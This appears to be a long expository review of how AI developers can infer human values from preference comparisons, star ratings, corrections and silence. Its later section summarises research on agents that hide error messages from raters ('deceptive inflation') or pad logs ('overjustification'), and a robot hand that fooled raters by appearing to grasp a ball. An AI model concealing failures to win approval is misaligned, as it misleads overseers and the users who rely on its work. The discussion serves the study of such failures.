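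In their model, each rater has fixed tendencies on a given question. Each time, the rater prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1) or has no preference (0). Let m be a rater's average answer. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m across raters, is the overall lean towards A.
- τ, the variance of m across raters, is the stable disagreement.
- α is the average chance of having no preference.

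If the form forces a choice, the model assumes that raters without a preference pick A or B with equal probability. A then wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes, so anonymous votes identify μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes say nothing more about τ and α than

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every pair of values within these limits fits the same votes. Even if A gets 70% of the votes, so that μ = 0.4, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6. At the upper end, 40% of raters prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60% have no preference and split their votes evenly.

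The table shows how two changes to the feedback channel separate the explanations of an even split.

| | Share of forced votes for A | Same rater gives two different answers | Raters who use an abstain option | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans a different way each time | 50% | 50% of the time | None | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | Never | None | 1 | 0 |
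| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% of the time | All | 0 | 1 |

Asking the same rater twice identifies τ. Two answers multiplied together give +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. For two different raters, this product averages μ². For one rater answering twice, it averages m², and the average of m² across raters exceeds μ² by exactly the variance, τ. In terms of how often answers differ,

disagreement between different raters = (1 − μ²)/2

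disagreement of a rater with herself = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

τ = 2 × (disagreement between raters − disagreement of a rater with herself)

If different raters disagree 50% of the time and the same rater disagrees with herself 30% of the time, then τ = 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4.

Quite different populations can have a τ of 0.4. Half of the raters might pick A 82% of the time and the other half 18%. Or 20% might always pick A, 20% always pick B, and the remaining 60% pick at random. Those 60% may be undecided or may have no preference, so α can still be anything from 0 to 0.6.

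An abstain option identifies α directly, as the share of raters who use it. It also identifies μ, but not τ. If 20% abstain and the rest split evenly, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.8. Identifying all three numbers therefore requires both repeated questions and an abstain option, and the two together are sufficient.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The formula for τ assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, apart from her fixed tendencies. Real raters may remember their first answer. Suppose every rater is undecided and picks at random, but 40% of the time she recalls her first answer and repeats it. Otherwise she picks at random again and contradicts herself half the time, which makes 30% of the time overall. The formula again gives τ = 0.4, although this population has no stable disagreement.

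Stable disagreement can also look smaller than it is, because a rater may take the second question as a hint that her first answer was wrong and change it.

When a rater answers the same question twice, a single pair of answers can't show whether a match comes from memory or a mismatch comes from a genuine change of mind. Varying the delay between the two answers can help. If raters are consistent because they remember their first answer, they should contradict themselves more often after a month than after a minute. Genuine changes of mind would have the same effect, so an increase in contradictions doesn't show which is responsible. But consistency after a month is better evidence of a stable preference than consistency after a minute.

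The assumption that forced answers split evenly is just as doubtful. Suppose 25% of raters prefer A, 35% prefer B and 40% have no preference, but three-quarters of those without a preference pick A when forced to choose. A then gets 25% + 30% = 55% of the votes, although more raters prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the developer doesn't know how forced answers split, anonymous votes do not identify even μ. The lean in the votes may differ from the true lean by as much as α.

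If raters without a preference click the first answer, shuffling the order of the two answers removes the resulting bias, because each answer then comes first equally often. Shuffling doesn't help if they click the longer answer. They would also pick that answer again if asked twice, so repeating the question would make them appear to have a stable preference for it.

An abstain option makes the assumption unnecessary only if raters use it as intended. A rater who abstains to save effort produces the same response as one who has no preference. The section after next discusses people who answer firmly without a settled opinion.

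### Reducing noise, personalising or asking again

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three numbers into a decision rule. The rule is to ask again in a more informative way or make no choice when α is above a chosen threshold, to personalise when α is low but τ is high, and to treat the disagreement as noise and average it out when both are low. Anonymous votes aren't enough to apply this rule. If two populations produce identical votes but require different actions, any procedure that uses only those votes will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

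The test of the rule used 360 simulated questions, 120 for each of the three actions. The anonymous votes had the same distribution in all three groups. The thresholds for τ and α were both 0.15.

| Correct action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce noise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask again | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Each question had 512 anonymous votes, plus 2 to 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with an abstain option. The anonymous votes alone did no better than chance. Adding the repeated pairs identified the questions that called for personalisation but not those that called for asking again, and adding the abstain option did the reverse. Each addition alone could identify only two of the three actions, so its accuracy could not exceed two-thirds, while using both reliably identified all three.

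The simulated raters had no memory of their first answers, and those without a preference split evenly. The experiment therefore confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, and that a modest number of extra answers can be enough. It provides no evidence about how human raters behave. A test with people would need questions where the researchers already know why raters disagree.

How a developer should spend its budget depends on which of the three diagnoses is correct. If the disagreement is noise, more votes on the same questions, clearer text, or more time for each answer will help. If many raters have no preference, forcing more votes mostly adds random answers, so the developer should find out why they have none. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" identify how common each response is, which a single abstain button doesn't.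 Asking raters twice with the abstain option available also shows whether the same people keep abstaining.

Stable disagreement needs the most interpretation because it may come from different values or from different readings of the task, and τ is the same for both. Different values are a reason to personalise. If raters read the task differently, as when some judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, it would be better to fix the instructions or train a separate reward model for each goal. The developer can tell the two causes apart by giving everyone the same explicit instructions and measuring τ again, since only disagreement about the task should shrink.

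Personalising isn't always possible or desirable. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The developer then needs one answer for everyone, so it matters again how strongly each side feels. In the example that opened this section, τ is 0.96 whether the majority or the minority has the stronger preference, and nobody abstains in either case. Repeated votes and an abstain button would show that the 60/40 split is real and lasting. But to choose the answer with the higher average, the developer would still need data on how strong the preferences are, such as what each person would give up to get their preferred answer.

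## What ratings and corrections reveal

Stars have no fixed unit, unlike the dollar amounts that labellers offered for better answers, so the gap between five stars and two doesn't directly measure how much more a user likes one answer than another. Each person forms a private judgment and then applies a reporting rule that turns it into a score, and the developer sees only the score. If one user gives an answer four stars and another gives it three, the first may like it more or may just be more generous with stars.

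### Uneven gaps between scores

Even if everyone follows the same reporting rule, average ratings depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a developer wants to know whether new or experienced users are more satisfied with an assistant.

| | 1 star | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average, equal gaps | Average, uneven gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 3.40 | 3.50 |
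| Experienced users | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 3.30 | 3.75 |

In the first average, the stars are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of satisfaction. In the second, they are worth 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, so going from two stars to three adds three times as much satisfaction as going from four to five. Both keep the scores in order and fit the data perfectly, but they give different answers about which group is more satisfied, and more ratings would not settle which answer is right.

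The reversal is possible because neither group is ahead at every cut-off. Fewer new users give at least three stars (60% against 90%), but more of them give at least four (50% against 40%). Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, prove that a difference keeps its direction under every relabelling of the scores if and only if it has the same direction at every such cut-off. A developer can check this in a minute before reporting an average.

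Passing the check is not quite enough, because people who give the same score may differ. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) derives the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness without assuming how happiness is distributed. On a three-point scale, nobody in the happier group can give the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group can give the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must also be at least the share of the other group giving the middle one. The conditions are this strict because the top answer sets no upper limit on happiness, so even a few people in the less happy group who choose it could be happy enough to raise their group's average above the other's.

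Economists usually get around this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group. That secures the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose happiness h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we stretch the scale by replacing h with exp(ch). The average becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which rises with the spread, so a group with a lower mean μ₂ and a larger spread σ₂ overtakes the other once

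c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, any c above 0.45 is enough. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller spread, stretching the scale in the other direction has the same effect. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings about happiness, including the effects of marriage and disability, and none held without an assumption about the distribution.

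One of the nine findings that Bond and Lang say can be reversed is that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that such reversals require people to use the scale in implausible ways. If only the gaps between the three answers can vary, this finding reverses only when the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". They concede that such a ratio may be plausible, but no choice of gaps makes the reversed result statistically significant.

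The most thorough evidence lies between the two positions. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur re-estimated over 28,000 coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60% can change sign if the answers carry only ordinal information, and about 25% can if people use the scale in ways that the paper's experiments suggest are plausible. In those experiments, people spaced the answers almost evenly. The paper's measure of unevenness runs from 0, when all gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap spans the whole scale. The gaps in the table above score 0.2. Changing them from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.8 lowers the score to 0.08 and still reverses the order of the two groups.

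The relative sizes of effects were much less robust than their signs. Estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job varied substantially even with modest unevenness. A developer can therefore usually trust ratings to show that a large, precisely measured improvement is an improvement, but using them to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a friendlier tone is much riskier.

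Response times can help with ratings, as they did with comparisons. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) show that with two possible answers, one group is happier on average if, within every time limit, it has at least as many "happy" answers and no more "unhappy" ones. The result assumes nothing about the distribution of happiness, but it requires everyone to draw the line between the answers in the same place. It doesn't extend to middle answers, because someone moving away from one threshold is moving towards another. In their survey of about 8,000 people, they could often rank groups when the question had two answers, but never when it had three. Timed thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may therefore reveal more than untimed five-star ratings.

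### Strict and generous raters

People may also follow different reporting rules. Bond and Lang point out that when a question has three possible answers, the data cannot show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more answers, they could test whether people shared a common rule, assuming a normal or log-normal distribution of happiness, and they rejected it every time. The Happier Lives Institute's *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* replies that people try to use a scale as they expect others to, which would keep their rules similar. That seems more likely for familiar questions about life satisfaction than for a new form about the quality of chatbot answers.

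Ratings of AI outputs vary at this level of detail. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), three raters scored on a five-point scale how far passages of about 150 words leaned politically. Two careful readers chose different scores about four times in ten, but they differed by more than a point only about one time in ten.

A standard way to separate the rater from the output is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries:

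log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the aspect being rated, and τ_c is the difficulty of getting from score c to the next. If one rater scores only system A's summaries and another scores only system B's, raising A's quality and the strictness of A's rater by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so we cannot tell from the ratings which system is better. Having both raters score some of the same summaries fixes this, provided each rater is equally strict with both systems.

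The model gives each summary a single quality, so it treats a rater who honestly dislikes everything as strict. If every rater scores every option, this doesn't change which option has the highest average, because it shifts all of that rater's scores by the same amount. Differences in how much of the scale raters use can change which option wins. Suppose one rater gives answers A and B scores of 5 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 4. A wins on average, 4 to 3. But if the second rater avoids the ends of the scale and records a four-point difference as one point, B should win. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, treat this habit, called central tendency, as a separate rater effect from strictness.

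Replacing people with AI raters doesn't remove the problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-question hate speech form that people had already used. The models put the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but set a much higher bar for the most severe questions. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another, yet the thresholds between its five answers came out in the wrong order, so high agreement did not mean the scale was working.

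### Anchoring vignettes

Reporting rules are easier to compare if everyone also rates something that is the same for all of them. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) does this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical people that respondents rate on the scale they use for themselves. One vignette from a health survey, quoted in Bauhoff's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, describes Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week and plays soccer. Paul's mobility is the same whoever reads about him, so if people rate it differently, they must be using the scale differently.

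A developer could do the same with two fixed answers, one mediocre and one good:

| | Mediocre answer | Good answer | New answer | Position of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between the two |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between the two |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Above both |

Raters 2 and 3 seem to agree about the new answer when their raw scores are compared. But when each rater's score is measured against their own scores for the fixed answers, raters 1 and 2 agree, and rater 3 likes the new answer more than they do.

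This correction assumes that everyone perceives the fixed cases in the same way and that each person scores them by the same rule as everything else. The first assumption is hard to satisfy when the ratings are about taste. A programmer may find a terse piece of code excellent while a beginner finds it useless, and treating their scores as different uses of the scale would erase a real difference. The method is safer for qualities that don't depend on the reader, such as accuracy. Some of these can also be checked against outside evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) gives the example of comparing people's ratings of their own health with medical tests.

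The result can also depend on which fixed answers the developer picks. Suppose experts and beginners both rate a new answer 4. Both groups rate the first fixed answer 3, but experts rate the second one 3 and beginners rate it 2. If the developer compares the groups using the first fixed answer, they seem to like the new answer equally, but with the second, beginners seem stricter by a point and so must like the new answer more. The developer cannot tell from the scores which fixed answer the two groups perceive alike. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding test questions that work differently for different groups, confirms that the choice of anchors, such as these fixed answers, affects the estimated difference between groups.

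### Corrections as choices

Instead of scoring a bad draft, a user may simply fix it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating a correction, like most other feedback, as a choice from a set of options C, which the person may never have seen listed. A grounding function ψ maps each option to the behaviour it leads to. The chance of choosing option c is then

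P(c) = exp(βr(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βr(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is softmax choice again, but now the developer has to guess the options. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

Suppose a user changes the greeting in an email that an assistant drafted, then sends it. The edit shows that the new version is better than the draft, but it shows that no other email would have been better only if the user was choosing among all possible emails. The options we assume also affect how strong a preference we infer. Say a log records the user making this change in 80% of similar drafts, but not what happened in the rest. With β = 1, if the only alternative was to leave the greeting alone, the edit is better than that by ln(80/20) = 1.4. If there were ten equally good alternatives, each has a 2% chance, and the edit is better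 than any of them by ln(80/2) = 3.7.

We should also subtract the effort each correction takes from its reward before comparing the options. If changing the greeting takes one minute and rewriting the email takes ten, a user who changes only the greeting shows that a full rewrite would add less than nine minutes' worth of further improvement. A developer who ignores effort would conclude that a rewrite would add nothing.

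Physical corrections of robots raise the same problem. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have made. If they can move the arm only 10 cm but the developer assumes they could have moved it 30, they will seem to prefer 10 to 30. The grounding, which maps each push to a path for the robot, is also a guess. Jeon and colleagues describe methods that bend the robot's whole path smoothly through the new point, so the push also changes where the arm goes at earlier and later moments. But someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop may care only about the moment when it passes over the laptop.

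A person who switches a robot off chooses to have it stay where it is rather than continue. This shows that the person expected continuing to be worse than stopping, but not what the robot should have done instead. If the person could also have corrected the robot, switching it off may be evidence that stopping was more appropriate than any correction, or there may not have been time for anything else.

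Expectations affect approval too. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished behaviour according to how it compared with what they expected. Users who come to expect more from an assistant may therefore give a thumbs-down to answers they used to approve, even if their values haven't changed.

### Before and after the intervention

The timing of a correction is also evidence. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns both the timing and the content of corrections into comparisons. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects. After an intervention, the corrected movement should be better than the one the robot had planned. For the period before it, Wang and Fitzgerald try two assumptions: that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse,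 or that they thought it improved to a peak and then got worse.

The two tests were to infer where the robot was supposed to place the object and to predict how soon the person would intervene. The table shows results from the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose between versions of the method. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Comparisons used | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
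|---|---|---|
| After: corrected path better as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| After: corrected path better at each of 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: each moment worse than the last | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: rise to a peak, then a drop | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The point-by-point comparisons after the intervention were best for finding the goal, and the steady decline before it was best for predicting the timing. In the final comparison, a method that combined the two did about as well as the better one on each test, and it remained accurate for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

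These tests fall short of showing what people value. Wang and Fitzgerald used the true goals in training and did not use the learned values to control a robot. The assumption of a steady decline also requires that the person was watching. Someone who looks up from a phone and immediately stops the robot leaves the same record as someone who watched with growing concern.

Nor does timing separate how much people dislike the behaviour from how reluctant they are to step in. One of the methods in the study, adapted from earlier work, gives the chance of intervening at any moment as

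Φ((V_h − V_r − c) / σ)

where V_h is the value by the person's own standards, V_r is the value they expect from the robot, c is a threshold for intervening, σ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding 3 to V_h at every moment and 3 to c leaves all the predictions the same. The direction of the correction doesn't help, because it depends only on differences in V_h between possible next positions.

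### What silence can mean

Every run in that study included a correction, but most outputs of a deployed system get none. Suppose an assistant writes 100 reports and the user edits 20 of them. A serious error left in a report wastes ten minutes later, a minor one wastes one minute, and fixing either takes two. The user fixes an error if they notice it and fixing it would save time. The table gives three explanations for why the user didn't edit the other 80 reports.

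| Why the user left 80 reports alone | Reports with a serious error | With only a minor error | Reports read | Reports edited | Cost of the errors left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were fine | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 minutes |
| The user didn't look at most of them | 80 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 600 minutes |
| Their errors weren't worth fixing | 20 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 minutes |

In each case the developer sees 20 edits, all correcting serious errors, and 80 untouched reports. Under the first explanation, the assistant needs no change beyond what the edits show. Under the second, three-quarters of the untouched reports contain a serious error, so training the assistant to treat them as approved would reinforce its mistakes. Under the third, the errors are too small for the user to fix one by one, but they add up to an hour per 100 reports, which may be enough to justify improving the assistant.

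A log of which reports the user opened would help with the second explanation, since it would show that they opened 25 reports instead of 100. But a user can open a report without reading it, and even a careful reader can miss errors they are unable to recognize. The user may also open only the 25 reports that seem risky and find 20 errors, in which case the 75 they skipped may all be fine.

Recording how long each edit took measures the effort of the corrections the user made, but not of those they decided against. Changing the effort required is more informative. Suppose the developer adds a button that repairs a marked sentence in half a minute, and offers it on a random selection of reports. Minor errors are then worth fixing. Under the third explanation, the share of reports that the user edits would rise from 20% to 80% where the button is available, while under the other two it would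 stay at 20%.

The developer can also pick reports at random and ask the user to check them, listing any errors and how much each would matter. Out of ten such reports, we would expect about two to have serious errors if the rest were fine, and about eight if the user hadn't been looking. If the other errors weren't worth fixing, we would expect about two reports with serious errors and six with minor ones. The selection should be random because the reports people choose to check are not typical of the rest. It would also show whether a user opens only the risky ones. People who have been asked to find errors may list things that would never have bothered them, so the request should ask how much each error matters. For robots, the developer can similarly show people randomly chosen recordings of uninterrupted runs and ask whether, and when, they would have stepped in.

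## Raters who see too little or have no settled preference

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. They knew what they wanted and answered sincerely, yet their answers rewarded the wrong behaviour. Other raters see everything but have no settled view of it. In either case, the answers may not contain the value the developer is looking for.

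### A clean log with two explanations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what happened. A view o, such as a log file, could come from several courses of events s. The rater has a belief B(s | o) about which of them occurred, and judges the view by its expected value:

V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

where G(s) is the true return of s. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model with V as the score. Unlimited comparisons reveal the differences in V, which are belief-weighted averages, and nothing more about G.

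Suppose an AI agent tries to install software and the rater reads only the log. If the log contains an error message, the installation failed, and we give that outcome a value of 0. If the log is clean, either the installation succeeded, which is worth 10, or it failed and the agent suppressed the error message, which is worth −5 because the user will rely on software that doesn't work. A rater who thinks one clean log in five comes from a hidden failure values a clean log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7.

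Standard training assigns that 7 to whatever behavior produced the clean log, so an agent whose installation fails can raise its score from 0 to 7 by hiding the error. After a success, the agent can also print a long log that proves the software works. If reading the long log lowers the outcome's value to the user by 2, to 8, the agent still scores higher than it would with a clean log, because the long log leaves no doubt that the installation succeeded. The table assumes that half of all installations succeed.

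| After a success | After a failure | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log | Error reported | 5 | 3.5 |
| Long log | Error reported | 4 | 4 |
| Clean log | Error hidden | 2.5 | 7 |
| Long log | Error hidden | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The rater's values put the four policies in exactly the wrong order. Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors deceptive inflation, because the agent earns a higher score by making the rater overestimate its results. Printing the long log is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true value so that the rater underestimates its results less. They prove that when training favours a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same view.

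Making raters more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. In an example from the paper, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a second package. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may have hidden a failed attempt or never tried. A visible failure carries a penalty of 5 and a hidden one a penalty of 5 + r. The agent benefits from hiding failures as long as the rater, seeing such a log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% when r = 5. Above that level, hiding no longer benefits the agent, but the rater also suspects an agent that simply stops after installing the drivers. Training then makes the agent try the second installation with full logging, even when it is too likely to fail to be worth trying, because the log rules out a hidden failure.

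### What remains open when the developer knows the rater's beliefs

Suppose the developer finds out that the rater's suspicion is 20%. Write S for the value of a success and H for the value of a hidden error, both relative to a reported error. The comparisons show that 0.8S + 0.2H = 7. The true values, S = 10 and H = −5, satisfy this equation, but so do S = 8 and H = 3. These are a witness pair, because the agent should report its failures under the true values and hide them under the others. (The long log doesn't settle the matter unless the developer knows what reading it costs. A success worth 8 and a reading cost of 0 would also explain its score.)

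Lang and colleagues prove a general version. A rival return function fits all the comparisons exactly when it differs from the true one by a constant plus some function G′ with

Σ_s B(s | o) G′(s) = 0 for every view o

where G′ must itself be the return of some reward function. In the example, G′ takes 2 from a success and adds 8 to a hidden error. Unlike potential shaping, G′ can change which policy is best. Sometimes the requirement that returns come from step-by-step rewards rules out every G′ except zero, and knowing the rater's beliefs is then enough to recover the return up to a constant.

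In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case did not determine which policy was best.

Varying the rater's beliefs can separate S from H, much as varying the chance of rain separated a commuter's beliefs from their values. Suppose the rater learns that 60% of the clean logs in another batch hide an error. A clean log from that batch is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1 to them, and combining this equation with the one from the first batch gives S = 10 and H = −5. The developer doesn't need to know the beliefs perfectly, because once no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If the developer thought the rater's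 suspicion of the first batch was 25% instead of 20%, they would infer an H of −5.9 instead of −5.

But the rater's beliefs must differ enough between batches. If their suspicion were 20% for one batch and 22% for the other, but the developer estimated the second at 25%, the developer would calculate H as +2.2, and the agent would learn to hide its errors.

### Modelling what the rater notices

Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack, because nobody reading a log forms a probability for every possible course of events. The true return is the sum of the features present, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The rater's score is the same sum over the features they believe are present. The developer must know both sets of features and tries to infer the weights.

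In one example, a rater judges four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability. Since the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the value the rater places on vulnerabilities never affects a score, and a reward function that gives vulnerabilities a positive value fits the scores perfectly. Adding one piece of code whose vulnerability the rater notices fixes this. Suppose the code with the missed vulnerability scores 1, and similar code with a noticed one scores −3. A vulnerability must then be worth −4, so a developer who knows about the missed one can correct the first score to −3, even if the rater never notices it.

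More generally, the values are identifiable if adding and subtracting multiples of the believed features in the examples can reproduce the true features of every possible output. Lang and Forré also prove that the model of the rater's beliefs can be broader than the true model, provided it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can and the data leave no ambiguity within it. A broader model may need more varied examples because there is generally more to determine. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

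Raters may also have false beliefs about what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and a clumsy car that learns from this preference may drive over the edge. In the paper's experiment with human raters, changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. It might therefore help to tell raters in the instructions how well the trained system is likely to perform, if the developer can predict that.

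### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it reveals about the installation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller views: show the rater whether the software runs | How bad a hidden error is | Takes time, and the rater may not understand what they see |
| Inspection tools: let the rater run tests or question the agent | Whether a particular log hides an error | Tests miss what nobody thought to check, and the agent's answers may be false |
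| Delayed outcomes: ask again after a week of use | Errors that have caused trouble by then | Misses slow or silent harm, and other causes affect the rating |
| Measuring beliefs: ask how likely a hidden error is | The weights, 80% and 20% | Does not separate S from H unless the beliefs vary |

Showing raters more of each record answers the question fastest. With β = 1, a rater who sees both records in full prefers a reported error to a hidden one 99% of the time if H = −5, but only 5% of the time if H = 3, so a few comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two cases. A developer could show full records for a small random sample and partial views for the rest, and Lang and colleagues mention mixing expensive and cheap evaluations in this way. However, learning that hidden errors are bad doesn't reveal which logs contain them. The reward model also has to receive the full record, or it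 will keep giving every clean log the same score.

Questioning the agent takes less work, and it means we no longer need to know what the rater believes, but we do need to know whether the agent reports what it knows in terms the rater understands. A test that runs the installed program avoids that problem for the errors it covers. Even a complete view is not enough for a rater who lacks the expertise to judge it. For example, someone who reads every line of a mathematical proof may still not know whether it is correct.

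### Answers from people with no settled view

Even a rater who sees and understands everything may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place answers on a spectrum by how much they reveal about a person's values. At the bottom are non-attitudes, which people give when they have no opinion but are asked for one. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers on some political issues changed almost at random between interviews. Constructed preferences reveal a little more. People form them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they shift with the wording. Genuine preferences, at the top, are mostly stable over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat misread instructions and similar faults as a separate category, measurement artifacts.

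They propose repeating the question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking about other items that involve the same value. The section on disagreement covered repeated questions and abstentions. Rewording can also detect preferences that depend on how the question is worded. None of these checks detects a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "comforting".

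Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing data sets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical replies differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

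In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that a researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings of those two versions differed by 15 points, so either the wording influenced many people or they saw a real difference that the researcher did not.

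The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. But the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by only about half as much. The labels come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters disagreed with panels from the full pool on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Some labels would also change if half of the raters were removed at random, and the paper gives no figure for that.

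The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly selected prompts. Requests on one theme can differ in severity, so a rater who scores mild requests differently from dangerous ones looks less consistent than one who gives them all the same score.

Filtering is safe if the people it removes have no view at all, but it makes the average too severe if they have milder views that they hold less firmly. This is the same problem as in the survey with missing answers, except that the developer has the answers and decides to ignore them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models, but they estimate that repeating 5% of the questions to find inconsistent raters would add only $250 to the $5,000 budget of a project with 10,000 ratings.

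When a preference depends on the wording, unlimited data identify a separate answer for each wording, and the developer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a rater picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. If the developer uses both wordings equally often, A wins 60% of the time. If the second is used three times as often as the first, A wins only 45% of the time, so the majority choice changes even though the rater's preferences are the same.

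### Raters under strain

A rater's state of mind may also affect their answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the answers comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, that reply's overall share rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting reply.

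Adding raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this shift. The shift could also be hard to measure precisely, because people who share conditions give less independent answers. With figures Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose for illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would give about as much precision as 48 independent raters.

We cannot tell from the choices alone whether strain is responsible, because calm raters with a slight preference for comforting replies would also produce a 53% share. Records of what each rater had recently read, and for how long, would help tell these explanations apart. Randomly assigning raters to different material would give more convincing evidence, but exposing people to distress for research needs ethical review.

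People outside an AI company can run the audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose. It uses 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety questions, collects at least five replies to each from every model, and measures features such as how soon a reply offers validation. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model. It would check whether the measurements are reliable and vary as expected, but not whether raters' states caused the differences. The paper reports no pilot results and no causal test. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little about people who compare chatbot replies.

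### Can data identify values on reflection?

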